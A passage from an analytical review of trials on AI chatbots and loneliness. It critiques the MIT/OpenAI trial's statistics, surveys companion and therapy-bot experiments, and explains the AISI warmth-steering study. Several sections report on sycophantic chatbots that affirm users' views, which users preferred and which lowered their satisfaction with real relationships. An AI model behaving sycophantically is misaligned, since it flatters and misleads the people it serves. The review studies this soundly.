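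A correction like that is needed here because the trial compares two voices with text, and two types of prompt with open-ended chat, on four outcomes, which takes 16 tests. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

The March version also seems to have overstated its precision. There were about 327 people in each mode. Initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, which leaves a scatter of roughly 0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²), or 0.37 points, that the initial score doesn't explain. The standard error of a difference between two modes, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is then about

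0.37 × √(2 / 327) ≈ 0.029 points.

The neutral voice's advantage of 0.04 points is 1.4 standard errors. If the voice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, but the March version gives 0.5%. The 0.5% would be right for a sample four times as big. Treating each participant's four weekly records as four people would produce this error, though there may be another explanation. The revised results look right for 981 people. The coefficient for initial loneliness is 0.86, and its 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.90 is about as wide as it should be.

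Holding daily time constant caused a separate problem in March. The trial assigned modes at random, but the modes changed how long people talked. Comparing people who talked for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice. If keen people tend to be lonelier, voice will seem to protect against loneliness even if it has no effect.

The revised null result is fairly informative about use of five minutes a day over four weeks. The standard error for a difference in loneliness between two modes is 0.029 points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.06 points, or 0.07 SD, either way. The choice between text and voice probably didn't change loneliness by as much as 0.2 SD. The trial can't establish whether it would at an hour a day, because no participant averaged even half an hour.

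### The objections

News reports differed on whether heavy use caused the loneliness. The MIT Media Lab's site gives one report's headline as *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, which is a causal claim. Another, MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, reports more carefully that heavy use "did correlate with more loneliness".

Critics replied within two months of the March version that the trial doesn't support claims of harm. Their main argument runs as follows:

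1. Nobody randomised daily time.
2. People who were lonelier or more distressed to begin with probably chose to talk for longer.
3. Adjusting the final score for the initial score doesn't remove this difference.
4. So the link between time and loneliness may reflect who the heavy users were, and an analysis of *changes* in loneliness would have dealt with part of the problem.

The first premise is true and is enough to make the finding observational. The second is plausible, given what surveys and panel studies have found about lonely people and chatbots. The third is half right. The critics underrate adjustment, which removes the part of the initial difference that the questionnaire captured. But it leaves some of the difference behind, and the remedy they propose mostly fails.

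Even perfect adjustment for initial loneliness would not rule out reverse causation, because the team measured time spent using ChatGPT over the same four weeks in which loneliness could change. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result, and would count as a heavy user whose loneliness rose.

The critics also object to the choice of comparison group. The March analysis compared personal and non-personal conversations with open-ended ones, which could themselves be personal, and the critics would have used the non-personal group as a kind of placebo. This matters little, because the difference between the personal and non-personal groups can be calculated from either baseline. If the personal group is 0.03 points lonelier than the open-ended group and the non-personal group is 0.01 points lonelier, then the personal group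 is 0.02 points lonelier than the non-personal group. The critics add that a waiting-list group would be unsuitable because it couldn't separate the effect of an intimate conversation from the effect of any conversation. That is correct for their question, but testing whether chatbot use makes people lonelier at all would require a group without a chatbot, which the trial lacked.

The critics looked at graphs of outcomes against time spent with the chatbot and found that heavy users with non-personal prompts seemed to do worse on most outcomes than heavy users with personal ones. They took this as a sign that intimate conversation isn't the problem. But participants in each condition also chose how long to use the chatbot, so the slopes in these graphs have the same weakness as the overall slope. If the critics dismiss the overall slope as confounded, they can't rely on these slopes either.

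They also argue that five minutes a day is too little to make anyone lonelier or dependent, so it is more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot. This is plausible, since 10 extra minutes of conversation a day probably would not do much to an adult's social life in a month. However, participants' time in the trial may understate their total chatbot use. About a third had used other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week, and a person who talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes when asked for five may also be using those more.

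The same argument counts against the critics' conclusion. They say the trial's main lesson should be that people were less lonely afterwards, which they connect with the benefits of feeling heard. If five minutes a day is too little to harm people, it's odd to assume that it is enough to help them. The average fall in loneliness is also weaker evidence than the link with daily time, because it has no comparison group. The link with daily time at least comes from comparing people who went through the same four weeks, adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. The critics rightly warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

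### Would change scores have helped?

The critics' remedy was to analyse the change in loneliness instead of the final score. The regression that Fang and colleagues used has this form:

final loneliness = *a* + *b* × initial loneliness + *c* × daily time + other influences

The number *c* is the coefficient in dispute. Subtracting initial loneliness from both sides gives

change in loneliness = *a* + (*b* − 1) × initial loneliness + *c* × daily time + other influences.

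Only the coefficient on initial loneliness changes, from 0.88 to −0.12. Regression software chooses the coefficients that make the unexplained part as small as possible. That part is the same for each person in both equations, so the software will return the same coefficient on daily time, *c*, with the same standard error. Switching to change scores therefore does not reduce confounding as long as initial loneliness stays in the model.

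The critics' example is a very lonely man whose total falls from 32, the maximum on the eight-item scale, to 22. If he was a heavy user, he would lower *c* and make chatting look helpful. The critics fear that he would make it look harmful, because he is still lonelier than most participants. The average initial total was about 18. If the average stayed there, the regression would predict a final score for him of about 18 + 0.88 × 14, or 30. He finishes 8 points below that.

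A researcher could also drop initial loneliness from the right-hand side, which amounts to assuming that *b* is exactly 1. This does give a different answer. It assumes that heavy and light users' loneliness would have changed by the same number of points if they had used the chatbot for the same amount of time each day. That is reasonable if heavy users are lonelier for lasting reasons, such as living alone.

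Comparing changes in loneliness is misleading if people talk more during a bad patch. Suppose heavy users start at 50 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 because they are having a bad month, and would have recovered to 45 without the extra conversation, while light users stay at 40 throughout. If the extra conversation adds 3 points, the heavy users finish at 48, 2 points below where they started. Heavy use then appears to have reduced loneliness by 2 points, even though it increased it by 3.

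So each method can mislead, often in opposite directions. Keeping the baseline in the model tends to make chatting look harmful if lonely people chat more for lasting reasons, while dropping it tends to make chatting look helpful if their reasons are temporary. Reporting both estimates would show how much the conclusion depends on which of these is assumed. The critics also suggest keeping the weekly measurements in the analysis. This would help show when loneliness changed, but participants' daily chatting time still wouldn't be random.

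### What an imperfect baseline leaves behind

Adjusting for initial loneliness does not fully account for it, for the same reason that an ordinary cross-lagged model does not. One questionnaire score measures loneliness imperfectly, so daily time with the chatbot can predict later loneliness by reflecting the part that the score missed, even if talking had no effect.

The size of the error depends on the questionnaire's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting, underlying loneliness. Suppose the reliability is 0.85, underlying loneliness correlates with daily time at 0.2, and chatting doesn't change anyone's loneliness. The initial and final scores then correlate with each other at 0.85, and each correlates with daily time at 0.2 × √0.85, or 0.184.

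In a regression with two predictors, the standardised slope for daily time is its correlation with the final score, minus the part that runs through the initial score, divided by the share of daily time's variance that the initial score doesn't account for:

(0.184 − 0.85 × 0.184) / (1 − 0.184²) ≈ 0.029.

So if daily time had no effect, loneliness would still appear to rise by about 0.03 SD for each SD of daily time. A larger trial wouldn't remove this error and would make the false slope more likely to be statistically significant. More generally, with reliability *R* and a correlation of *r* between underlying loneliness and daily time, the false slope is *r*√*R*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *r*²*R*).

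| Reliability of the questionnaire | False slope if *r* = 0.1 | False slope if *r* = 0.2 | False slope if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| 0.85 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

A reliability of 0.85 is a reasonable guess for this trial, because in the invented population it would produce a coefficient of about 0.84 on initial loneliness, close to the 0.86 and 0.88 that Fang and colleagues report. The correlation of 0.2 is less certain. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between loneliness and session length among users of companion chatbots, and a correlation that low would make the false slope half as large.

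### What does a coefficient of 0.03 mean?

The published coefficient for loneliness in March was also 0.03, but that doesn't mean the false slope explains all of it. The false slope is in SDs of loneliness per SD of daily time. The published coefficient appears to be in points on the four-point loneliness scale, because the standard errors implied by the paper's p-values are larger for outcomes with more widely spread scores. Its unit of time is unclear, and could be a minute or an SD.

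The paper's graphs show time in minutes. If 0.03 is the rise per extra minute, someone who talked for 15 minutes a day would finish 0.3 points (0.4 SD) lonelier than someone who started out equally lonely and talked for five, which is a large difference. If people's daily averages had an SD of 2.5 minutes, which is a guess, the coefficient would be 0.03 × 2.5 / 0.77, or about 0.10 SD of loneliness per SD of time. The false slope of 0.029 would account for less than a third of that.

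If 0.03 is instead the rise in points per SD of time, it equals 0.03 / 0.77, or about 0.04 SD. The false slope would then account for about three quarters of the published association, and ordinary confounding by things like unemployment could easily explain the rest.

The second reading, with time in SDs, fits the paper's p-values better. In the March version, the slope of social contact against time differed by 0.05 between the neutral voice and text, with a p-value that implies a standard error of about 0.017. If precision is overstated as much as in the comparisons between modes, the standard error should be about 0.018 with time in SDs, or about 0.007 with time in minutes and an SD of 2.5 minutes. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the association with loneliness was small and that much of it could be an artefact of the questionnaire.

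The unit of time also matters for the critics' claim that the effects are too small to be important. They treat coefficients of 0.05 as correlations of 0.05 without checking which unit applies. Doing so is about right for social contact if time is in standard deviations, but understates the association considerably if time is in minutes.

Measurement error is a less plausible explanation for the link with emotional dependence. If the published coefficient of 0.10 points is per SD of daily time, it equals about 0.14 SD of dependence, using the SD of 0.73 from the first dependence questionnaire. Initial dependence predicted final dependence with a coefficient of 0.76. If we take that as the questionnaire's reliability, lasting dependence would need a correlation of about 0.5 with daily time for measurement error alone to produce a slope of 0.14.

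Measurement error alone seems unlikely to explain that, but reverse causation could. People who grow fond of a chatbot in the second week will probably talk to it more in the third. In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues also report more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive. Liking the chatbot could lead people both to talk to it for longer and to say they would miss it. Some questions on these scales also partly measure use itself.

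### The small part of the dose that chance decided

This trial offers one way to get some randomised evidence about time spent with the chatbot. The modes were assigned at random, and that assignment led the engaging-voice group to use the chatbot for 1.81 minutes a day longer than the text group. If each extra minute raised loneliness by 0.03 points, and the voice affected loneliness in no other way, the engaging-voice group should have finished about 0.05 points lonelier. Researchers call this an *instrumental variable* analysis, because it uses the random assignment as an instrument for studying something that people otherwise choose.

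The nudge was too weak to show whether extra minutes have an effect. The 95% interval for a difference between two modes extends about 0.06 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of 0.05. Dividing by 1.81 minutes gives an interval of about 0.03 points either way for the effect of each extra minute, which is as large as the effect in question. An expressive voice may also comfort or irritate people for reasons unrelated to time, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that to the extra minutes.

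## Trials that assign people to chat with a bot or do something else

Several research teams have randomly assigned some people to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else. This allows a comparison that was impossible in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where everyone chatted. The results depend heavily on what the other group did and on whether researchers measured loneliness minutes after a conversation or weeks later.

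### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from a series of experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one of them, people recruited online spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. They rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

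Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who talked to Jessie. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 10.3 points. The size of the benefit depends on which comparison group's change we subtract from that drop.

| Alternative activity | Change in loneliness with that activity | Extra relief from the chatbot (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 points up | 12 points (7 to 17) |
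| Watching YouTube | 3 points down | 4 points (−1 to 8) |
| Chatting with a person | 7 points down | 0 points (−7 to 6) |

The chatbot looks very helpful compared with doing nothing, but 5 points of the 12-point difference arise because sitting alone made people lonelier. On average, chatting with the bot was no better or worse than chatting with a stranger, though the interval is wide enough that either could have a real advantage.

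De Freitas and colleagues found that loneliness fell significantly with the companion but not with YouTube, and they conclude that the companion relieved it more. However, the interval for the difference between the two includes zero. The experiment also lost about half of its 601 recruits, mostly because they failed a confusingly worded comprehension question, though the researchers report similar results with those people included.

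A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, gives firmer evidence that a chatbot's manner affects loneliness. Everyone talked to GPT-4 for 15 minutes, under one of three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. A bot that would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar left loneliness about the same. The companion's advantage was 6.6 points over the assistant (about 4.4 to 8.9) and 9.2 points over the limited bot (about 6.9 to 11.6). People felt much more heard by the companion, which the researchers think explains most of the benefit.

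Some of the reported relief may come from politeness or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The guess is easy when people rate their loneliness before and after talking to a kind chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues addressed part of this problem in another experiment by asking 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation. Companion users still rated their loneliness 11.3 points lower than users of the limited bot did (about 7.2 to 15.4). But spending 15 minutes with a bot that refuses to discuss almost anything is irritating, so this comparison probably overstates Jessie's benefit.

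*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version of the paper, reports that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the drop in loneliness. A summary from the business school Sasin, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, adds that the loneliest people benefited most. Part of that pattern would appear with any activity, because lonelier people have more room to improve and some of them were having an unusually bad moment when first measured.

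### A week of daily conversations

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which people talked to a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. The analysis covers 314 people who chatted for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only answered the loneliness questions each day. Loneliness scores fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session. After chatting, people were about 5.5 points (roughly 1 to 10), or 0.18 SD, less lonely than the comparison group.

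The relief didn't build up over the week. Loneliness fell gradually at about the same rate in both groups, so the researchers attribute this decline to taking part in the study. Stronger evidence is that people in the chatbot group averaged 36.6 points before their daily sessions, while the comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days for which the paper's text gives figures. A conversation therefore seems to have done little for loneliness the next day. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas similarly describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

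More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the comparison group (23% against 14%), perhaps because their task took 20 minutes a day rather than 90 seconds. This could make the bot look better than it was if the people who disliked it left. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

This trial also found that people who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness, by 0.08 points per message. But they chose how much to write, and people who are enjoying a conversation tend both to write more and to feel better afterwards. The MIT and OpenAI trial's finding that more time with the chatbot was linked to greater loneliness has the same weakness.

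### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, over a longer period. They assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants submitted screenshots as proof and completed the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with games.

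The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader score for social health, or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, but with groups of this size, an interval for a difference in final scores extends about 0.31 SD either way. If the observed difference in loneliness was zero, an increase of more than about 0.3 SD is unlikely. If it was just short of significant, the data could be compatible with an increase of 0.6 SD. So three weeks of Replika probably didn't have a dramatic effect on the average participant, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

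One difference was that Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, though not by day 21. The questions ask whether people want or need company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Guingrich and Graziano treat this desire as a motive for seeking people out, which would make the higher scores a good sign, but a person whose needs are going unmet would also say yes.

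The trial provides little evidence that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, 22% of Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. However, researchers paid the trial's Replika users to use the app, and people who download it because they want a companion may find it much harder to stop.

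Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether vulnerable people reacted more strongly. They split the Replika users into a vulnerable group of 31, who had more mental health problems, loneliness and neuroticism and lower self-esteem and social health, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives, but the interval for this comparison extends about 0.45 SD either way, so the study would probably have missed a moderate difference in effect between the groups.

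### A supportive bot, a fellow student or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could substitute for a person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another new student they didn't know. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

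Only texting another student reduced loneliness. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students paired with a person and by around 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students in both texting groups sent 8 to 10 messages a day, so the number of messages doesn't explain the result.

Neither report gives a confidence interval for the comparison between Sam and the journal. With about 99 students in each group, an interval based on final scores alone would extend about 0.28 SD either way. Adjusting for initial loneliness would narrow that to about 0.17 SD either way if initial and final scores correlated at 0.8. The trial is therefore some evidence that two weeks with Sam didn't make students much lonelier than two weeks of journaling, but small harms and small benefits remain possible.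 The researchers warn that their results don't show that chatbots are harmful. Students also felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

Li suggests that another student helped, and a more empathetic chatbot didn't, because people need to give care as well as receive it. Students expressed more empathy to each other than to Sam, which fits her explanation but doesn't test it. A simpler possibility is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the participants with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. A stranger in De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment had no prospect of becoming a friend, which may be why a person did no better than the chatbot there.

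The human pairs also had the advantage of meeting briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas, whose own trials were more favorable to chatbots, raises this objection and adds that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both points weaken the conclusion that a person beats a chatbot. But neither explains why chatting with Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, unless poor memory made Sam much less effective.

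### Journaling, ordinary use and hobby talk

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 students in Singapore spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings journaling, in random order. Each session lasted at least five minutes. The small sample is more useful because every student did both.

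Average loneliness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.05 after the week of chatting and 2.04 after the week of journaling. The interval for the difference runs from 0.27 points lower after chatting to 0.29 points higher, or roughly a quarter of an SD either way. Dependence on AI was also similar (a difference of 0.05 points, interval −0.08 to 0.18). Self-esteem was 0.09 points lower after chatting, and the interval barely excludes zero (0.002 to 0.17 points lower).

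I would give the self-esteem result little weight. Ho and colleagues compared ten measures of wellbeing, so a single significant difference could easily be due to chance. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not the groups differed. Since they took no measurements before the first week, the gap could also mean that journaling raised self-esteem and chatting did nothing.

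In a five-week study of 149 people, described by Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues randomly assigned 89 to have at least 10 minutes a day of social and emotional conversation with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 60 to use the internet and AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. With groups this size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.33 SD either way, so the lack of a rise in dependence rules out only fairly large effects. The comparison group could also use chatbots, so the study estimates the effect of *extra* emotional use.

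Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, in which 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. About three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

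People who had sought advice had lower wellbeing immediately afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but after two to three weeks there was no difference. If the trial's nine conditions were equally large, the interval for the later comparison extends about 0.13 SD either way, making this the most precise null result among these trials. It rules out a moderate lasting harm from one conversation about a personal problem, relative to one about hobbies. It does not show whether either conversation was better than none.

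De Freitas and colleagues found immediate relief rather than an immediate dip in wellbeing, probably in large part because the comparison groups did different things. Talking about a failing relationship may well be better than sitting in silence but worse than talking about a hobby.

### When the bot always agrees

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a harm after three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters every other day with one of three AIs or to a group with no AI. The sycophantic AI affirmed the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

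People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.20 SD (interval about 0.05 to 0.35, assuming the four groups were equally large). Time spent with other people hardly differed (−0.03 SD, interval about −0.18 to 0.12). The researchers think people's standards changed. Those with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

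This is evidence that a feature of the chatbot can affect how people feel about their friends and family. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether using one is worse than not using one. For example, the neutral AI might have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged.

### Relief today, no change next month

A conversation can reliably make someone feel better without making them any less lonely a month later. Suppose that a daily session lowers loneliness by 6 points on the 100-point scale and that the relief lasts two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the reduction is 0.75 points, or about 0.025 SD, which is too small for any trial described here to detect.

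The questionnaires also measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment. Guingrich and Graziano had people rate how often statements such as "I have nobody to talk to" apply to them, and a pleasant 15 minutes with Replika may not change the truthful answer. In Li's trial, the same students were in a better mood after chatting but showed no effect on loneliness at the end.

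Another possibility is that relief reduces loneliness a little but makes people less likely to seek company, so that the two effects cancel out over several weeks. A separate experiment provides some evidence for the second effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then asked how they felt about discussing it with someone close to them. People who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly than those who had used the neutral one that they had already talked about it enough, by 0.26 SD (about 0.10 to 0.42), as would be expected if social displacement were beginning. But these were feelings about a future conversation, and in the three-week trial people with the sycophantic AI didn't spend measurably less time with others.

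### What the null results rule out

The table presents the multi-session trials and the advice trial in comparable terms. Where a result was not significant and its size is unknown, the figure is roughly how far the 95% interval extends on either side of whatever difference the researchers observed.

| Trial | Assigned use | Comparison | Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Answering questions only | Loneliness just after chatting | 0.18 lower (0.04 to 0.33 lower) |
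| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | Loneliness | Not significant (±0.31) |
| Li's trial at UBC | 8 to 10 messages a day for 14 days | One-sentence journal | Loneliness | Not significant (±0.17 to ±0.28) |
| Ho and colleagues | 5 minutes a day for 5 days | Journaling | Loneliness | 0.01 higher (0.25 lower to 0.27 higher) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute session | Talking about hobbies | Wellbeing 2 to 3 weeks later | Not significant (±0.13) |

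These results count against the idea that a few minutes a day with a chatbot soon makes the average person much lonelier. They can't rule out effects of around 0.1 SD, which are common in this field. A trial that compares only final scores needs about 770 people in each group to get a confidence interval of ±0.1 SD. The largest group in the table that used a chatbot for a week or more had 314.

### Therapy chatbots

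Trials of purpose-built therapy and wellness chatbots address a different question. In one that De Freitas describes, students assigned to use a wellness companion for six weeks had better wellbeing and less loneliness than students who received nothing. Some of that difference could come from hope and attention, which a good trial would give both groups. Luettgau and colleagues write that researchers don't yet agree on how well mental health chatbots work in the long term. Even excellent results wouldn't carry over to role-play on Character.AI. The makers of a therapy chatbot choose its goals and techniques, usually give it a programme to follow, and test it on people who want help with a particular problem, whereas people can talk to an open-ended chatbot about anything for as long as they like. For the same reasons, evidence of harm from companion chatbots wouldn't show that therapy chatbots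 are dangerous.

### Small doses and ordinary users

The trials assigned far less chatbot use than is typical of people who use AI socially. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours in total, and Chandra and colleagues' minimum was just under six hours over five weeks. Participants in Sahandi and Banks's survey of social users averaged five and a half hours a week. The trials also compared one small dose with none, or one kind of conversation with another. None assigned some people to 10 minutes a day and others to two hours, so they can't show whether harm rises with use or begins above a threshold.

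Most participants weren't heavy users or especially lonely. Only 36% of people in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial had used a chatbot before, and Petrova reports that the average student in Li's trial rarely felt deeply isolated. Dunn suggests that chatbots could be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Chatbots could also be more harmful to isolated people.

People in crisis are largely missing from these trials, for good reason. Luettgau and colleagues chose to test a single structured conversation in the general population rather than the intensive or crisis-driven use that raises the most serious concerns. They also ran software that checked the chatbot's messages and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, they estimate, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful response. Screening the messages was right,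 but it removed one way a chatbot might hurt someone.

These trials are too small to reliably detect rare reactions in any case. If one person in 1,000 reacted badly to Replika, a group of 78 users would have only about an 8% chance of including such a person. Even if all 78 were fine, the true rate of bad reactions could be as high as about 4%.

Random assignment also takes away the user's choice of chatbot, and that choice may be part of how harm happens. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. A trial that gives everyone a balanced chatbot will miss any harm that comes from people picking the one that agrees with them.

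Finally, loneliness may be the wrong outcome to measure if the harm develops slowly. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that someone could see less of other people without feeling lonely at first, and gradually lose the ability to connect with them. Five weeks is too short to detect this loss, and a loneliness questionnaire could miss it for much longer.

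## A trial that varied how warm the chatbot was

Other trials compared one small dose with none, but Kirk and colleagues tested several doses, defined by the chatbot's warmth rather than hours of use. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to openly affectionate, and asked everyone to talk to it for roughly the same time each day.

The trial is part of a programme at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, on what AI can get people to do. The institute has run dozens of such studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Kirk and colleagues first published their paper in December 2025, and a later revision changed some of the estimates.

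### How a steering vector sets the dose

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. If the activations are *A*, the vector is *v* and the multiplier is λ, the next layer receives

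*A* + λ*v*.

Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector was (0.1, 0.4, −0.2). With a multiplier of +1, the next layer would receive (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). With −0.5, it would receive (0.15, −1.2, 0.6). With a multiplier of 0, the model behaves as usual. The real lists contain thousands of numbers, and nobody chooses them by hand.

To find the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a "relationship-seeking" reply and a "relationship-avoiding" one. In a relationship-seeking reply, the bot might joke, express feelings, claim to have lived through something similar or confide in the user. The researchers trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They then applied it to the language model Llama-3.1-70B at multipliers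 of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

Users can talk a bot out of written instructions to be friendly, which would have been simpler to use than steering. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the warmth of instructed bots by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The warmth of bots steered at −1.5 or +1.5 changed by less than a quarter of a point. Llama without steering was as easy to shift as the instructed bots, so people assigned to a multiplier of 0 could partly choose how warm their bot was. The main analysis therefore compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. These four settings are milder than the ones in the simulations, so users may have had some influence over warmth there too.

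Before the trial, a calibration study tested the scale on 297 people. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and the coherence of the replies showed no significant trend. Without this check, a drop in appeal at the top of the scale could mean either that people dislike very warm bots or that strong steering produces garbled sentences.

Raising the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to +1.5 also increased scores on a test of sycophancy from 37% to 89%. The warm bots in the trial were probably also more agreeable, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that agreeableness can matter by itself.

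### Two experiments

In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults talked to their assigned bot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, or roughly two to three hours in total. The trial also randomly varied whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the bot could draw on their earlier conversations. Most people whose bot had this memory noticed it, but it made little difference to most outcomes. About 400 people were assigned to each level of warmth, and 89% of participants finished.

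In the second experiment, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later. The warmth levels and topics matched those in the first experiment, so the researchers could check whether one conversation had any lasting effect.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how likeable and engaging the bot was. Over the month, they rated the warm bots about 7 points more likeable and 5 points more engaging than the cold ones, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked at a warmth of around +0.5 and was lower at +1.

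Kirk and colleagues captured this bend by fitting a curve with squared and cubed terms. An invented curve of the same general shape is

appeal = 60 + 6λ − 4λ² − 3λ³.

| Multiplier (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 |

Researchers who tested only the two extremes of this curve would conclude that warmth raises appeal by 6 points. If they tested only 0 and +1, they would conclude that warmth slightly lowers appeal. They would miss the peak either way, which is the main reason to test several doses.

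The trial tested only five warmth settings, half a unit apart, so the true peak could be some way to either side of +0.5. Between those settings, the fitted curve depends on an assumption about its shape.

The researchers also measured attachment by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a feeling they call *separation distress*. It was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm bots than with the cold ones, and again highest at moderate warmth. Toning down an extremely affectionate bot might therefore make its users more attached to it. The warm bots also made people feel about 10 points better understood and rate the bot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend.

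The researchers suggest that very warm bots provoke something like the *uncanny valley*, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. That seems reasonable for a cross-section of British adults talking to a bot they didn't choose. People who download a companion app because they want affection may tolerate much more warmth, or enjoy it more, in which case their peak would be at a higher level of warmth.

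### Liking the bot less and missing it more

After the first conversation, people rated the warm bots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm bots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold bots rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold bots. Developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations. In this trial, ratings from the first conversation alone would have greatly overstated how much more engaging people found the warm bots after repeated use.

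Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all five versions, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of the multiplier. The average warm and cold settings (+0.75 and −0.75) are 1.5 units apart, so the gap in distress between them widened by about 0.9 points a week, or less than 3 points from the first week to the fourth. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, particularly by the warm versions.

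This attachment may not have grown steadily. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access to the bot. A month of growing attachment could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary sadness about the trial ending, which people might also have felt if it had ended after two weeks.

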